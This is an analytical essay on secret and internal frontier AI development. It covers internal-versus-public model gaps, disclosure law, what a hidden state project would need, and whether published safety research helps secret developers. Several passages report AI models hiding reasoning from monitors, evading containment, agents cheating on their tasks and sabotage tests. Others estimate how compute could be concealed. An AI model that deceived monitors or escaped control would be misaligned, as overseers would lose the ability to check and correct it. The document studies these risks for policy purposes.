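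None of this protects a leader from its nearest rivals. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can each advance the frontier without copying anyone, so a leader that pauses alone for three months is much more likely to be overtaken by one of them than by a follower that relies on copying others' methods.

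## How much powerful AI can be built out of sight

Public rankings put the leading companies only weeks apart, but they cover only models that outsiders can test. A company may have a much stronger model running on its own servers, and secret projects don't appear at all. A famous company can hide what its newest model does, but not the fact that it is building one. A government may be able to hide an entire project. An unknown group also has to hide its entire project, but it has far less money to work with.

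### Models that only their developers can use

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented example of the gap between internal and public AI, because Anthropic later published the dates. Early signs in training suggested the model would be very capable, and the company worried it might damage internal systems. Anthropic says that, for the first time, staff spent 24 hours reviewing a model's behaviour before letting colleagues use it widely. The model passed, and an early version went into internal use on 24 February 2026. Outsiders got a full description only in April, when selected partners received access. Anthropic's most recent risk report had covered nothing stronger than Claude Opus 4.6. The company's policy requires such a report to include an internal model only if Anthropic decides that the model adds significant risk.

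The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most concerning behaviour emerged only after the 24-hour review, while Anthropic was monitoring internal use. Nearly all the severe incidents involved early versions, and Anthropic considers the final version greatly improved. So almost nobody outside the company could have known how Mythos was behaving in the weeks when it behaved worst.

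The gap in ability was also large. Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, and Anthropic's staff reported that it made them four times as productive on average. Anthropic concluded that Mythos did not meet its threshold for automated research, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. Anthropic's policy did not require it to withhold Mythos from the public, so the size and length of the gap were largely the company's choice.

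Outsiders can also see the gap in mathematics, where they can check a proof without access to the model that produced it. In September, OpenAI said its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes the result more narrowly, as a solution to a version in which an outside force acts on the fluid. Pachocki later wrote that after OpenAI upgraded its internal model, answers to long-standing questions arrived one after another in a single Slack thread (Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*).

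On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge posted what he believes is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on the proof with Claude. It is written in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step. Eisenstadt and Metz report in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran the check successfully and knew of at least three others who had. But the software cannot check whether Alpöge stated the hypothesis correctly in Lean, so mathematicians still had to examine that themselves.

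Axios described the model Alpöge used as an unreleased research version of Claude. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* points out that his announcement did not specify a version. The announcement alone therefore doesn't show that the public Claude could not have done the same. It does suggest that the timing of such news depends heavily on insiders, since Alpöge asked Amodei for permission to announce the result and wrote that he could not bear to wait any longer.

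Companies have good reason to publicise mathematical results, which are impressive and harmless. These results show that an internal model is strong in mathematics but reveal little about how well it could attack computers or deceive the people monitoring it.

OpenAI's perplexity scores are a more systematic source. Mowshowitz reads the company's chart as showing a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that developers usually guard such figures as trade secrets and that no comparable ones are available from other companies. The public therefore knows that OpenAI has a better model than the ones it sells, at least at predicting text, but cannot make the same comparison for Anthropic or Google.

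### What insiders told Axios

On 24 November 2026, Mills reported in Axios that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. Her article draws on more than two dozen unnamed sources, and some of its claims have support elsewhere.

| Claim in the article | Who makes it | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones | Unnamed sources | OpenAI's perplexity chart shows a gap, but not how much it matters in practice |
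| These models are difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests | Unnamed sources | OpenAI has disclosed specific breaches, including the attack on Hugging Face |
| The most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for human monitors | Unnamed sources | Pachocki expects current methods of checking models' behaviour to get worse |
| Many employees doubt that the models can be released safely | Unnamed sources | Nobody has published a count |
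| New safety requirements could slow OpenAI's releases | An OpenAI spokesperson | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Anthropic may hold back even at a cost to itself | An Anthropic spokesperson | The spokesperson pointed to delays in pre-training a recent model, which allowed for more security |

Two dozen people are a small fraction of the two companies' staff, and those most worried may be the most willing to talk to a reporter. Even so, the article is good evidence that the disagreement inside the companies is serious. Some of the sources think researchers can fix the problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

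Mills also describes a debate about whether to stop releasing frontier models and reserve them for internal use. A company could still sell products built on such a model for business, science or mathematics, an option that Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* also reports. Customers would get some of the model's benefits but couldn't use it freely, which would make it harder for them to misuse. Withholding the models would also make the gap between internal and public AI permanent.

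Anthropic's spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, because the company's responsibility "starts in training and covers how we use models ourselves". Mythos supports this, since its worst behaviour occurred in internal use. An internal model can also help build its successor, which may inherit its flaws. Anyone who wants to keep a dangerous model internal therefore needs to argue separately that the company can control it.

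After the article appeared, Representative Greg Casar said Americans should hear directly from the employees raising the alarm, according to International Business Times' *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Sworn testimony would be easier to assess than anonymous quotations, because members of Congress could ask witnesses what they had personally seen.

### What the law lets companies keep private

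The law requires companies to disclose much less about models they use themselves than about models they release. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, examined how laws and bills from 2025 treat internal use, and found three gaps:

- **Scope.** It is often unclear whether a law covers internal use. An AI that helps build its successor is a research project and a working tool at the same time, and many rules treat the two differently.
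- **Timing.** Assessments go out of date. Staff can retrain an internal model every day and connect it to new tools without ever issuing a new version.
- **Information.** Regulators often don't know which internal models exist, because there are no customers, reviewers or competitors to tell them.

The EU's AI Act and the state laws in California and New York close these gaps only in part.

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
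|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover internal use? | Probably, when it happens in the EU, but this is untested | Yes, but it doesn't define the "extensive" use that triggers a review | As in California, for models developed or used in New York |
| What does the regulator receive about a purely internal model? | Mainly a general description of the company's safety procedures | Confidential quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk | Confidential quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk |
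| Who decides whether a model has changed enough to report? | The company | The company | The company |
| How soon must the company report a serious incident? | A duty applies throughout the model's life | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Must developers register? | Not for internal models as such | No | Yes, every two years |

Both state laws shorten the incident deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

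The EU AI Act applies when somebody puts an AI system into service, which includes supplying it for "own use". It exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think that using AI to speed up commercial model development should not qualify. A company must report a model's abilities in detail only when it places the model on the market. Regulators may therefore know a company's general policy and later hear about an accident, without learning in between what the model could do.

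California and New York require a company to publish a report on a model only before giving it to a third party, so Anthropic owed Californians no public report on Mythos from 24 February until its partners got access. The state might have received a summary of the risks from internal use, but it would not have had the test results or an independent way to check the summary.

In Kwon and Casper's example of the timing gap, a company assesses a model in January, then retrains it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the model may be far more capable, but if the company considered each change minor, it can wait until the next quarterly summary to report them.

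Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill, officials could demand a developer's code, training data and weights, but they would first have to know which developer to ask. The bill's ban on deploying noncompliant systems applies only when a system is made available outside the company that developed it. A company could run a powerful internal system for years without anyone noticing that it had broken the law, unless an employee spoke up. SB 53 protects employees who do, but only if their job involves managing critical safety risks, and the RAISE Act has no equivalent protection.

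### The law in December 2026

SB 53 is in force, but the RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, though proposals have become much stricter during 2026.

A bipartisan House draft in June would have required large developers to disclose catastrophic risks and barred states from regulating AI development for three years (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). It could have replaced the state rules on internal use with weaker ones. A Senate draft in September added a power to block unsafe models but would also have overridden state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Ten days later, Gold (2026) reported a measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure (*Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*).

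By 4 December there were three more ambitious bills, none of which would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), *The strongest AI bills yet*). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which gives no obvious protection against a model that its developer never releases. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use as well.

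Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, which would be July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027. That is four months after the date by which OpenAI's leaders expect AI may be doing a significant fraction of the company's research. Some oversight may start sooner, because a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. How much those auditors learn about internal models will depend on the access companies give them.

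### What companies could disclose

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed in October that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists in detail what developers should disclose about models that do sensitive work such as AI research. The list covers models that the public can also use, because a released model may have more freedom and weaker safeguards inside the company.

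They would ask the company how its internal model compares with public ones, how long the model works without human direction, and what share of the changes to the company's training process a human expert reviews. They would also ask whether the company has tried to make the model fool its monitors, which uses of the model the company prohibits, and roughly how many employees have access to it.

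Some of this information would help competitors. If a company revealed that it had moved most of its computing power to internal research, rivals might hurry to do the same. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose that companies publish general summaries and give sensitive details to regulators or to auditors bound by confidentiality. Outside inspection can also find problems that a company has missed. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

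The timing of reports matters as much as their contents. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting test scores at every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Under a 90-day rule alone, Anthropic would have had until late May to report on Mythos, later than it did voluntarily. In the spring of 2026, the top-ranked model typically held its place for about seven weeks, so a quarterly report could miss a whole generation of models. Requiring a report at every major update would solve this, provided the company did not decide which updates count as major.

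Kwon and Casper suggest basing the duty on what a system does, for example whether the system has access to sensitive infrastructure or does work the company relies on. Alternatively, the duty could apply once a company has used a set total amount of computing power to run a model. Regulators could check this threshold more easily, but it might cover harmless systems and miss dangerous ones.

### What a hidden state project would need

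A government can hide an AI project in two ways. It can secretly take over a company's work and keep using the company's data centres, where outsiders can see the buildings but not what the computers are doing. Or it can build new data centres and hide those too. The first is much easier, so a country with a large AI industry has an advantage.

Nobody can count the projects that have escaped detection, but one can estimate what a project of a given size would need and ask whether a government could hide it. The figures below are rough calculations for a separate training run lasting 100 days. They assume that each chip, like Nvidia's H100, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, runs at 40% of that speed, costs $30,000, and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking.

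| Calculations used in training | Chips | Cost of chips | Power | Average American homes using the same power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵, the EU's threshold for stricter duties | 2,900 | $90 million | 4 megawatts | 3,400 |
| 10²⁶, the size in Kwon and Casper's example of a covered internal system | 29,000 | $900 million | 40 megawatts | 34,000 |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | $9 billion | 400 megawatts | 340,000 |

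A government could put 4 megawatts of computers in an ordinary factory. It could probably hide 40 megawatts on an industrial or military site that already uses a lot of electricity. A 400-megawatt site would need the output of a sizeable power station. Nearly all of that energy would be given off as heat, which satellites with thermal cameras might detect, and the transformers and cooling equipment would also be hard to disguise. On these assumptions, a state could plausibly hide a run of 10²⁶ calculations, but hiding one of 10²⁷ would be much riskier.

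The size of a secret project depends heavily on the assumptions. A project that spread its 10²⁶ calculations over a year would need only about 8,000 chips and 11 megawatts. Newer chips do more work with the same electricity, and a government could divide the computers between several sites, though this would make training somewhat slower. But a project also needs computing power for experiments and for running its finished models, so it needs more than a single training run uses. It also has to keep up with the frontier, and a run that is easy to hide may produce a system that has fallen behind by the time it is finished.

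Few companies can make advanced chips, so sales of them leave records. A government that cannot make its own has to buy them, perhaps through companies in other countries. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 performed like the chips in the table and belonged to one project, they could complete a run of 10²⁶ calculations in three weeks. They probably went to many buyers, but the estimate shows that sales records alone could miss a large project.

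A dispute in late 2026 illustrates how hard it is even for a manufacturer to trace its chips. The Singapore data centre company Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress he had not known of any diversion through the company. Hashim and colleagues report that Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged his earlier claim to have counted every chip Nvidia shipped there. The allegations do not establish that anyone used the chips for a secret AI project.

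### The Soviet bioweapons programme

In November 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered American stocks destroyed. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, then secretly expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical business. Its former deputy director, Ken Alibek, later wrote that it employed about 30,000 people at its peak.

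In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident but could not prove it. Western governments grasped the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

The programme shows that a state can hide a huge project from its rivals for well over a decade despite a treaty and a deadly accident, though the treaty had no inspections. It also shows that restraint does not necessarily reassure a rival. Alibek said he and his colleagues did not believe the Americans had really stopped.

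The Soviet case is weaker evidence that American restraint caused the Soviet expansion. The Soviet biological weapons programme was already decades old by 1969, and scientists had urged the leadership to catch up with the West in molecular biology. The United States also did not clearly lose by stopping, since it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A country that gives up a lead in AI might lose more, because an AI system that does research can help its owner extend the lead.

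Biological weapons are also easier to hide than frontier AI. The equipment resembles what vaccine makers use, and it needs little electricity. A secret AI project as large as the one in the last row of the table would be far more visible from above. But an AI project that used existing data centres would, like Biopreparat, have an innocent explanation for its buildings.

The Soviet program Biopreparat is particularly useful for judging whether staff would expose a secret project. It went about 15 years before its first senior defection. If all 30,000 employees had known the secret throughout, that would be one exposure per 450,000 years of work, and a project with 1,000 such people would have less than a 1% chance of exposure within three years. If each person instead had a 0.1% chance of revealing the secret in any year, the three-year chance of exposure would be 95% with 1,000 people and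 26% with 100.

The true Soviet rate was higher, because most employees knew only part of the secret and there were fewer of them at first. Even so, the comparison suggests that a closed state can prevent leaks far better than an American company can. Two dozen people spoke to Axios within months, whereas a Soviet scientist who talked risked prison. Staff are therefore likely to provide the most evidence about companies already known to exist.

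### Flyorov and the silent journals

A lack of published research helped reveal the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union. In 1940, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov and his colleague Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without any outside cause. In early 1942, while serving in the air force, Flyorov visited a university library in Voronezh to see how physicists abroad had responded. He found no response, and he saw that leading Western scientists had stopped publishing about nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working secretly on a bomb. That April he wrote to Stalin, urging him to start a Soviet project.

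Flyorov was right, but Soviet spies had already reported on British bomb research in 1941, so it is hard to say how much his letter changed. He could also infer from the silence only that a project probably existed, not how far it had got or whether it would succeed.

His inference was strong because physicists normally published such work. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a country has a secret project, and that its scientists would stop publishing 90% of the time if it did. If scientists without a secret project stop publishing only 5% of the time, their silence raises the chance to 67%. If they stop 60% of the time anyway, it raises the chance to only 14%. These numbers are invented, but AI is now closer to the second case because companies routinely withhold their methods for commercial reasons.

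A sudden change may still be informative. If a Chinese company that had always published its models' weights stopped, and several well-known researchers disappeared from conferences, foreign governments would have reason to look more closely. They would need other evidence, such as chip purchases or new power lines, to distinguish a secret state project from an ordinary business decision. A careful government could also avoid giving the kind of clue Flyorov noticed by letting its scientists continue to publish less important work.

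### Groups that nobody has heard of

An unknown group that trained a frontier model from scratch would need the same resources as a state but lack a state's power to close off land or threaten its staff. It would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars, buy or rent tens of thousands of chips, and recruit people other companies also wanted to hire. It might rent chips from several cloud providers under different names, but each provider would still see part of the spending. A group that large probably could not stay unknown for long in an open society.

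A small group could take less conspicuous routes. It could retrain an open-weight model on its own machines, where the original developer would not see what it was doing. In early 2026, this meant starting about four months behind the best public models. The group could also distill a closed model, but that is easier to notice because it requires sending the model's owner a very large number of requests.

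Stealing a model's weights would give an unknown group the most capable system for the least computing power. The group would not have to train anything, and the chips needed to run a few copies would fit in a small room. The gap between companies' internal and public models makes this threat worse, because the most valuable weights may belong to a model that outsiders have never seen. Kwon and Casper note that competition also discourages companies from isolating such models properly, since strict security is expensive and slows down their research.

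Disclosure laws would do little about such a group. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require only large frontier developers to report risks from internal use, and in California a developer counts as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. A secret group that sells nothing would fall below that threshold, so the security of existing models and the records of chip sellers and cloud providers matter more here than any duty to report.

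## What published safety research does for developers who work in secret

Developers who work in secret can still read published safety research. If a university or a rival company publishes a way to make AI models more honest, a secret developer may adopt it and end up with a safer system. It may use the method to build a more capable or more saleable product, or it may ignore the method because applying it takes time. A safer system can also be more profitable, since customers may prefer an honest model.

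### What a secret developer would use

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are more likely to use safety techniques with a low "safety tax", meaning those that add little complexity and take away little of a model's ability. This tax matters a great deal to a developer in a hurry. The paper's proposed method adds synthetic text to a model's existing training data. It requires no new algorithm and seems to have only a marginal effect on general abilities, so a secret developer could copy it fairly easily.

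The method also has to fit the developer's system. A state programme that trains its own models could add such text during pre-training, but a small group that retrains a downloaded model could not, because someone else has already pre-trained it.

The developer's choice also depends on whether safety makes the system more useful to the developer. A company that sells a chatbot wants it to refuse criminals' requests, at least to avoid a scandal. A secret programme has less reason to want such refusals if its own staff are the only users. The responses below are guesses about how that kind of programme would act.

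| What the published method improves | Is the system more useful as a result? | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy about facts | Yes | Adopts the method |
| Resistance to instructions that attackers hide in documents | Yes, if the system reads outside material | Adopts the method |
| Doing what the user wants | Yes | Adopts the method and gets a more capable tool |
| Honesty towards its operators | Yes, but they may not notice the dishonesty | Adopts the method if it is cheap |
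| Refusal of harmful requests | Hardly | Ignores the method |

To weigh these responses against each other, suppose there is a probability *a* that a secret developer adopts a result, which cuts the risk from its system by a fraction *r*. There is also a probability *b* that the result speeds up its work, which raises the risk by a fraction *k*. If the effects are small, publication reduces the risk from that developer when

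*a* × *r* > *b* × *k*.

For example, if publishing a paper has a 30% chance of cutting the risk from a secret developer by a fifth and a 50% chance of raising it by a tenth, it lowers the risk slightly on average, because the expected reduction is 6% and the expected increase is 5%. If the developer ignores the paper, the risk doesn't change. This calculation leaves out careful developers, who can read the same paper.

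### Training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, began partly as safety research and helped to make chatbots commercially useful. It lets developers train a model towards goals that are hard to write down as rules. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to score answers so that its scores predict their choices. It typically estimates the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as

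1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If A scores one point higher, the estimate is 73%. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the original model to give answers with high scores.

Paul Christiano researched AI alignment at OpenAI and eventually ran its language model alignment team, according to Filan (2021), who interviewed him. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defends his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) between 2017 and 2020. By 2023, OpenAI had used RLHF to train ChatGPT, and critics were asking whether safety researchers had helped start a race.

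A critic commenting on Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success, and estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, partly because it started a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano replied that the underlying models had also improved a great deal since GPT-3, and that training on good example conversations would have worked about as well. He thought the team that built ChatGPT would have found RLHF, or something equally good, without him.

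Christiano guessed that AGI would arrive 1 to 4 weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would mean that RLHF brought AGI at least 4 to 8 weeks closer.

Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, provided a rough test. The critic called it economically unviable because it behaved so badly in public, and believed, based on another writer's guess, that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Sydney also searched the web, which gave hostile users another way to manipulate it, so even if the guess was right, the lack of RLHF may not be the only cause of its bad behavior.

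RLHF shows that a safety method can become part of a successful product, but not how much sooner powerful AI will arrive as a result. Christiano doesn't think such research is automatically beneficial. He thinks there is a better case that safety-minded people did harm by helping to train language models at all. That criticism applies more to the jobs they took than to the papers they published.

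### Automated safety research in 2026

A secret developer would need far fewer resources to use a more recent result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for ways to correct ten known faults, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). The paper's original title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, was broader.

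For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tried them on a small open-weight model (roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters) and shared the results. They repeated this for up to 48 hours, with each attempt using about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

The researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

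A model that improved from 40% to 85% would have closed 75% of the gap to 100%. The researchers combined several tests of each fault using a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if any one test showed no improvement. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents' best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while methods from six experienced human researchers averaged 20%. This comparison overstates the agents' advantage. Their best method was only about 20% better than the best human idea, and they could test and revise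 about 150 methods while the human researchers submitted theirs untested.

Anthropic has published the code so that other developers can use it on their own models. The agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model, and 74% of their methods trained the target model on text the model had written itself. A secret group could therefore apply many of these methods without a stronger model to learn from.

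The group could also repeat the search on its own model. Chen and colleagues estimate that each agent costs about $4 an hour, so running five agents for 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the use of the chips. The group would need access to a capable AI model to run the agents, and if it used Claude, Anthropic could see its requests. It would also have to watch for cheating, which the researchers found in 2.4% of the agents' attempts.

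A developer could use the same code to improve a model's programming or hacking by replacing the honesty tests with tests of those skills, because the agents try to raise whatever score they are given. A large company probably already has its own tools for this. A small group would gain more, although 30 minutes of training on one chip is unlikely to turn a weak model into a frontier one.

### Do the findings apply to stronger models?

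Published research may also fail to help because outsiders study weaker systems than the ones developers have internally, as they did while only Anthropic could use Claude Mythos. If their findings apply only to public models, a developer with a much stronger internal model can learn little from them, whether or not it works in secret.

Chen and colleagues offer some evidence that fixes found on small models also work on larger ones. The agents' methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In separate week-long experiments, agents corrected all ten faults together in models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters.

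The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5's best data set, with only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

This is encouraging, but the test was limited. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Opus 4.8 scores 158, a difference smaller than the usual uncertainty in such scores. The agent was also optimising for the type of simulated conversation used to measure its success. The researchers didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a developer might well do next.

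Christiano had expected some safety methods related to RLHF, such as having models debate each other, to start working on a fairly small version of GPT-3. He says he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. An outsider with access only to weak models might have abandoned methods that work on stronger ones.

Stronger models can also have faults that weaker models do not, or that were too minor in weaker models for anyone to test for. Other faults may appear only when an AI works on a task for days. Chen and colleagues worry that researchers will correct these faults more slowly than developers improve the models' abilities, because every experiment takes longer.

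*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research may contain errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, because much alignment research depends on judgements that are hard to check. Developers would then wrongly believe they had made a system safe. A secret developer that adopted flawed research might be particularly likely to make this mistake, since no outsider could examine its system and point out the error.

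### Giving outsiders access to stronger models

Companies can narrow this gap by letting outside researchers study models before release. UK AISI tested a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, along with two other Anthropic models, to see whether they would sabotage research they had been asked to help with, and found no sabotage. It also made its simulations more realistic, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. But the tests might not catch a sophisticated model that sabotages research only when it is confident of success.

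Companies can also ask outsiders to check their conclusions. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) found a very low but not negligible risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic published an independent review by METR alongside the report. But the report covered models Anthropic had already deployed, so outsiders learned little from it about what newer models could do.

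Kokotajlo has proposed giving thousands of researchers access to internal models. A smaller alternative is a private network in which independent researchers sign confidentiality agreements and share unpublished work with several companies. Many academics would be reluctant to join because they need to publish, and every additional member would increase the risk of a leak.

Secret developers could benefit from these schemes without taking part. If known companies let outsiders study their best models and publish the faults they find, a secret developer with a similar model could check it for the same faults.

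### MIRI's decision to keep its research private

In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, stopped publishing most of its results. Its new policy, "nondisclosed-by-default", was to keep each result private unless staff decided to release it, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) uses two mathematical examples to explain why publishing a safety discovery might be risky. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound. People can use it to work out how large an error could be, but it does not make ordinary calculations faster. If safety discoveries are like interval arithmetic, researchers should share them widely. Probability theory cannot recognise a picture of a cat by itself, but it was central to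 the development of machine learning systems that can. A safety discovery like probability theory might help somebody build more powerful AI years later, and MIRI thought it would be very hard to tell in advance which of the two a discovery would resemble.

MIRI's researchers also reported that they avoided some ideas for fear of where they might lead, and that they thought more freely in meetings whose contents would stay private.

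MIRI itself listed the main objections to keeping its research secret. It expected to get less feedback and to find it harder to recruit researchers and attract donations, and other groups would be unable to build on its work. It still expected secrecy to speed up its research significantly. Critics could add that a group that keeps partial solutions to itself has to find the rest with little outside help.

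Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy*, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that the private project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He said he did not know whether the team had carried out the research badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. The failure therefore doesn't prove that secrecy was a mistake, though outsiders couldn't check the work for errors because they never saw it.

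MIRI changed its strategy again in 2023, putting policy and communications ahead of research because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough, according to its *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*.

One of MIRI's assumptions also weakens its argument for secrecy today. In 2018 it wrote that the risk of helping AI developers mattered less if AGI was near, since a new theory would have little time to influence how they built it. OpenAI now expects that AI may do a significant fraction of its research by 2028, which leaves far less time than the five or ten years in which MIRI worried that insights might produce results.

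### Sutskever's email

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a different argument for secrecy in a 2016 email, which Willison (2024) quotes. He considered a "hard takeoff", in which an AI very rapidly becomes far more capable, and supposed that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI. If OpenAI published everything, he argued, an unscrupulous developer with enormous computing power could use its work to build an unsafe system. He concluded that as AI got closer, "it will make sense to start being less open", but for the time being he favoured openness because it helped OpenAI recruit.

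This is a good reason to withhold methods that make AI more powerful, but not methods that make it safer. If safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, a developer that lacks safety methods is more likely to build an unsafe system. An unscrupulous developer might ignore safety research, but publishing it at least makes it available to them. Methods like RLHF are exceptions to this distinction because they make AI both safer and more powerful.

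OpenAI has since become much less open about how it trains its models. That slows rivals down, but perhaps not by much, given how quickly they caught up with o1.

### When publication helps attackers

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask whether publishing a result helps people misuse a technology more than it helps others protect themselves. They say this depends on whether attackers could have discovered the result themselves and are able to apply it, and on whether defenders can find a remedy and spread it widely.

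Publishing a flaw in software often helps defenders, because the manufacturer can write a fix within weeks and send it to users automatically, but publishing a way to make a dangerous virus may not help them, because there might be no vaccine. Shevlane and Dafoe think AI is often closer to the virus case. For example, criminals have used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone, and society can't easily stop people from trusting familiar voices. The two researchers tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security in a significant fraction of cases.

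Researchers who favour openness reply that attackers will build such systems anyway. When OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2 in 2019, two master's students at Brown University made and published their own version to show how easy it was. Shevlane and Dafoe answer that less capable attackers matter too, and many of them could not have done the same work. But the effect of withholding a model can be temporary, since anybody can now download open-weight models far more capable than GPT-2.

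According to Shevlane and Dafoe, a publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a result but could not have discovered it themselves. A state programme with excellent scientists could probably discover many safety methods itself. A small group that retrains open-weight models is more likely to be in the zone, so published code will affect its work more, for better or worse.

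Their argument is mainly about deliberate misuse. In an appendix, they note that when people cause harm through carelessness, the solution may be to fix the technology itself. A published safety method is that kind of fix, so the case for publishing it is much stronger than the case for publishing a way to fake voices.

Publishing a test is riskier than publishing a fix. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, and a detector for its articles. When the team removed the articles the detector flagged, the remaining ones were harder to detect. A developer could similarly train a model to pass a published honesty test without making it honest. Researchers can reduce this risk by publishing their methods but keeping some tests private, much as Chen and colleagues hid one test of each fault from their agents.

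A method that works perfectly can also be dangerous if the developer has bad intentions. Alignment training makes an AI do what its operators want, even if they want to censor a population or seize power. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, and proposes that alignment papers include a short assessment of this risk. *Position* (2026) warns that censors could use alignment methods, but still opposes stopping the research because badly aligned AI is already harming people and would do more damage as it became more autonomous.

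Whether a result is safe to publish depends partly on which secret developers might use it. A careless company that adopts a better method for controlling its AI is less likely to cause an accident. The same method would also reduce the risk of an accident for a government planning to use AI against its own citizens, but it would make the plan more likely to work.

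## Whether familiarity with similar AI helps against an escaped system

If a secret developer's AI escapes, the result depends largely on the people whose computers it reaches. Experience with similar AI helps with some parts of the response much more than with others.

### The steps of a response

| Step | What defenders have to do | What experience with similar AI can add |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Notice the intrusion among ordinary alerts | Knowledge of how AI agents behave, and AI tools that sort alerts |
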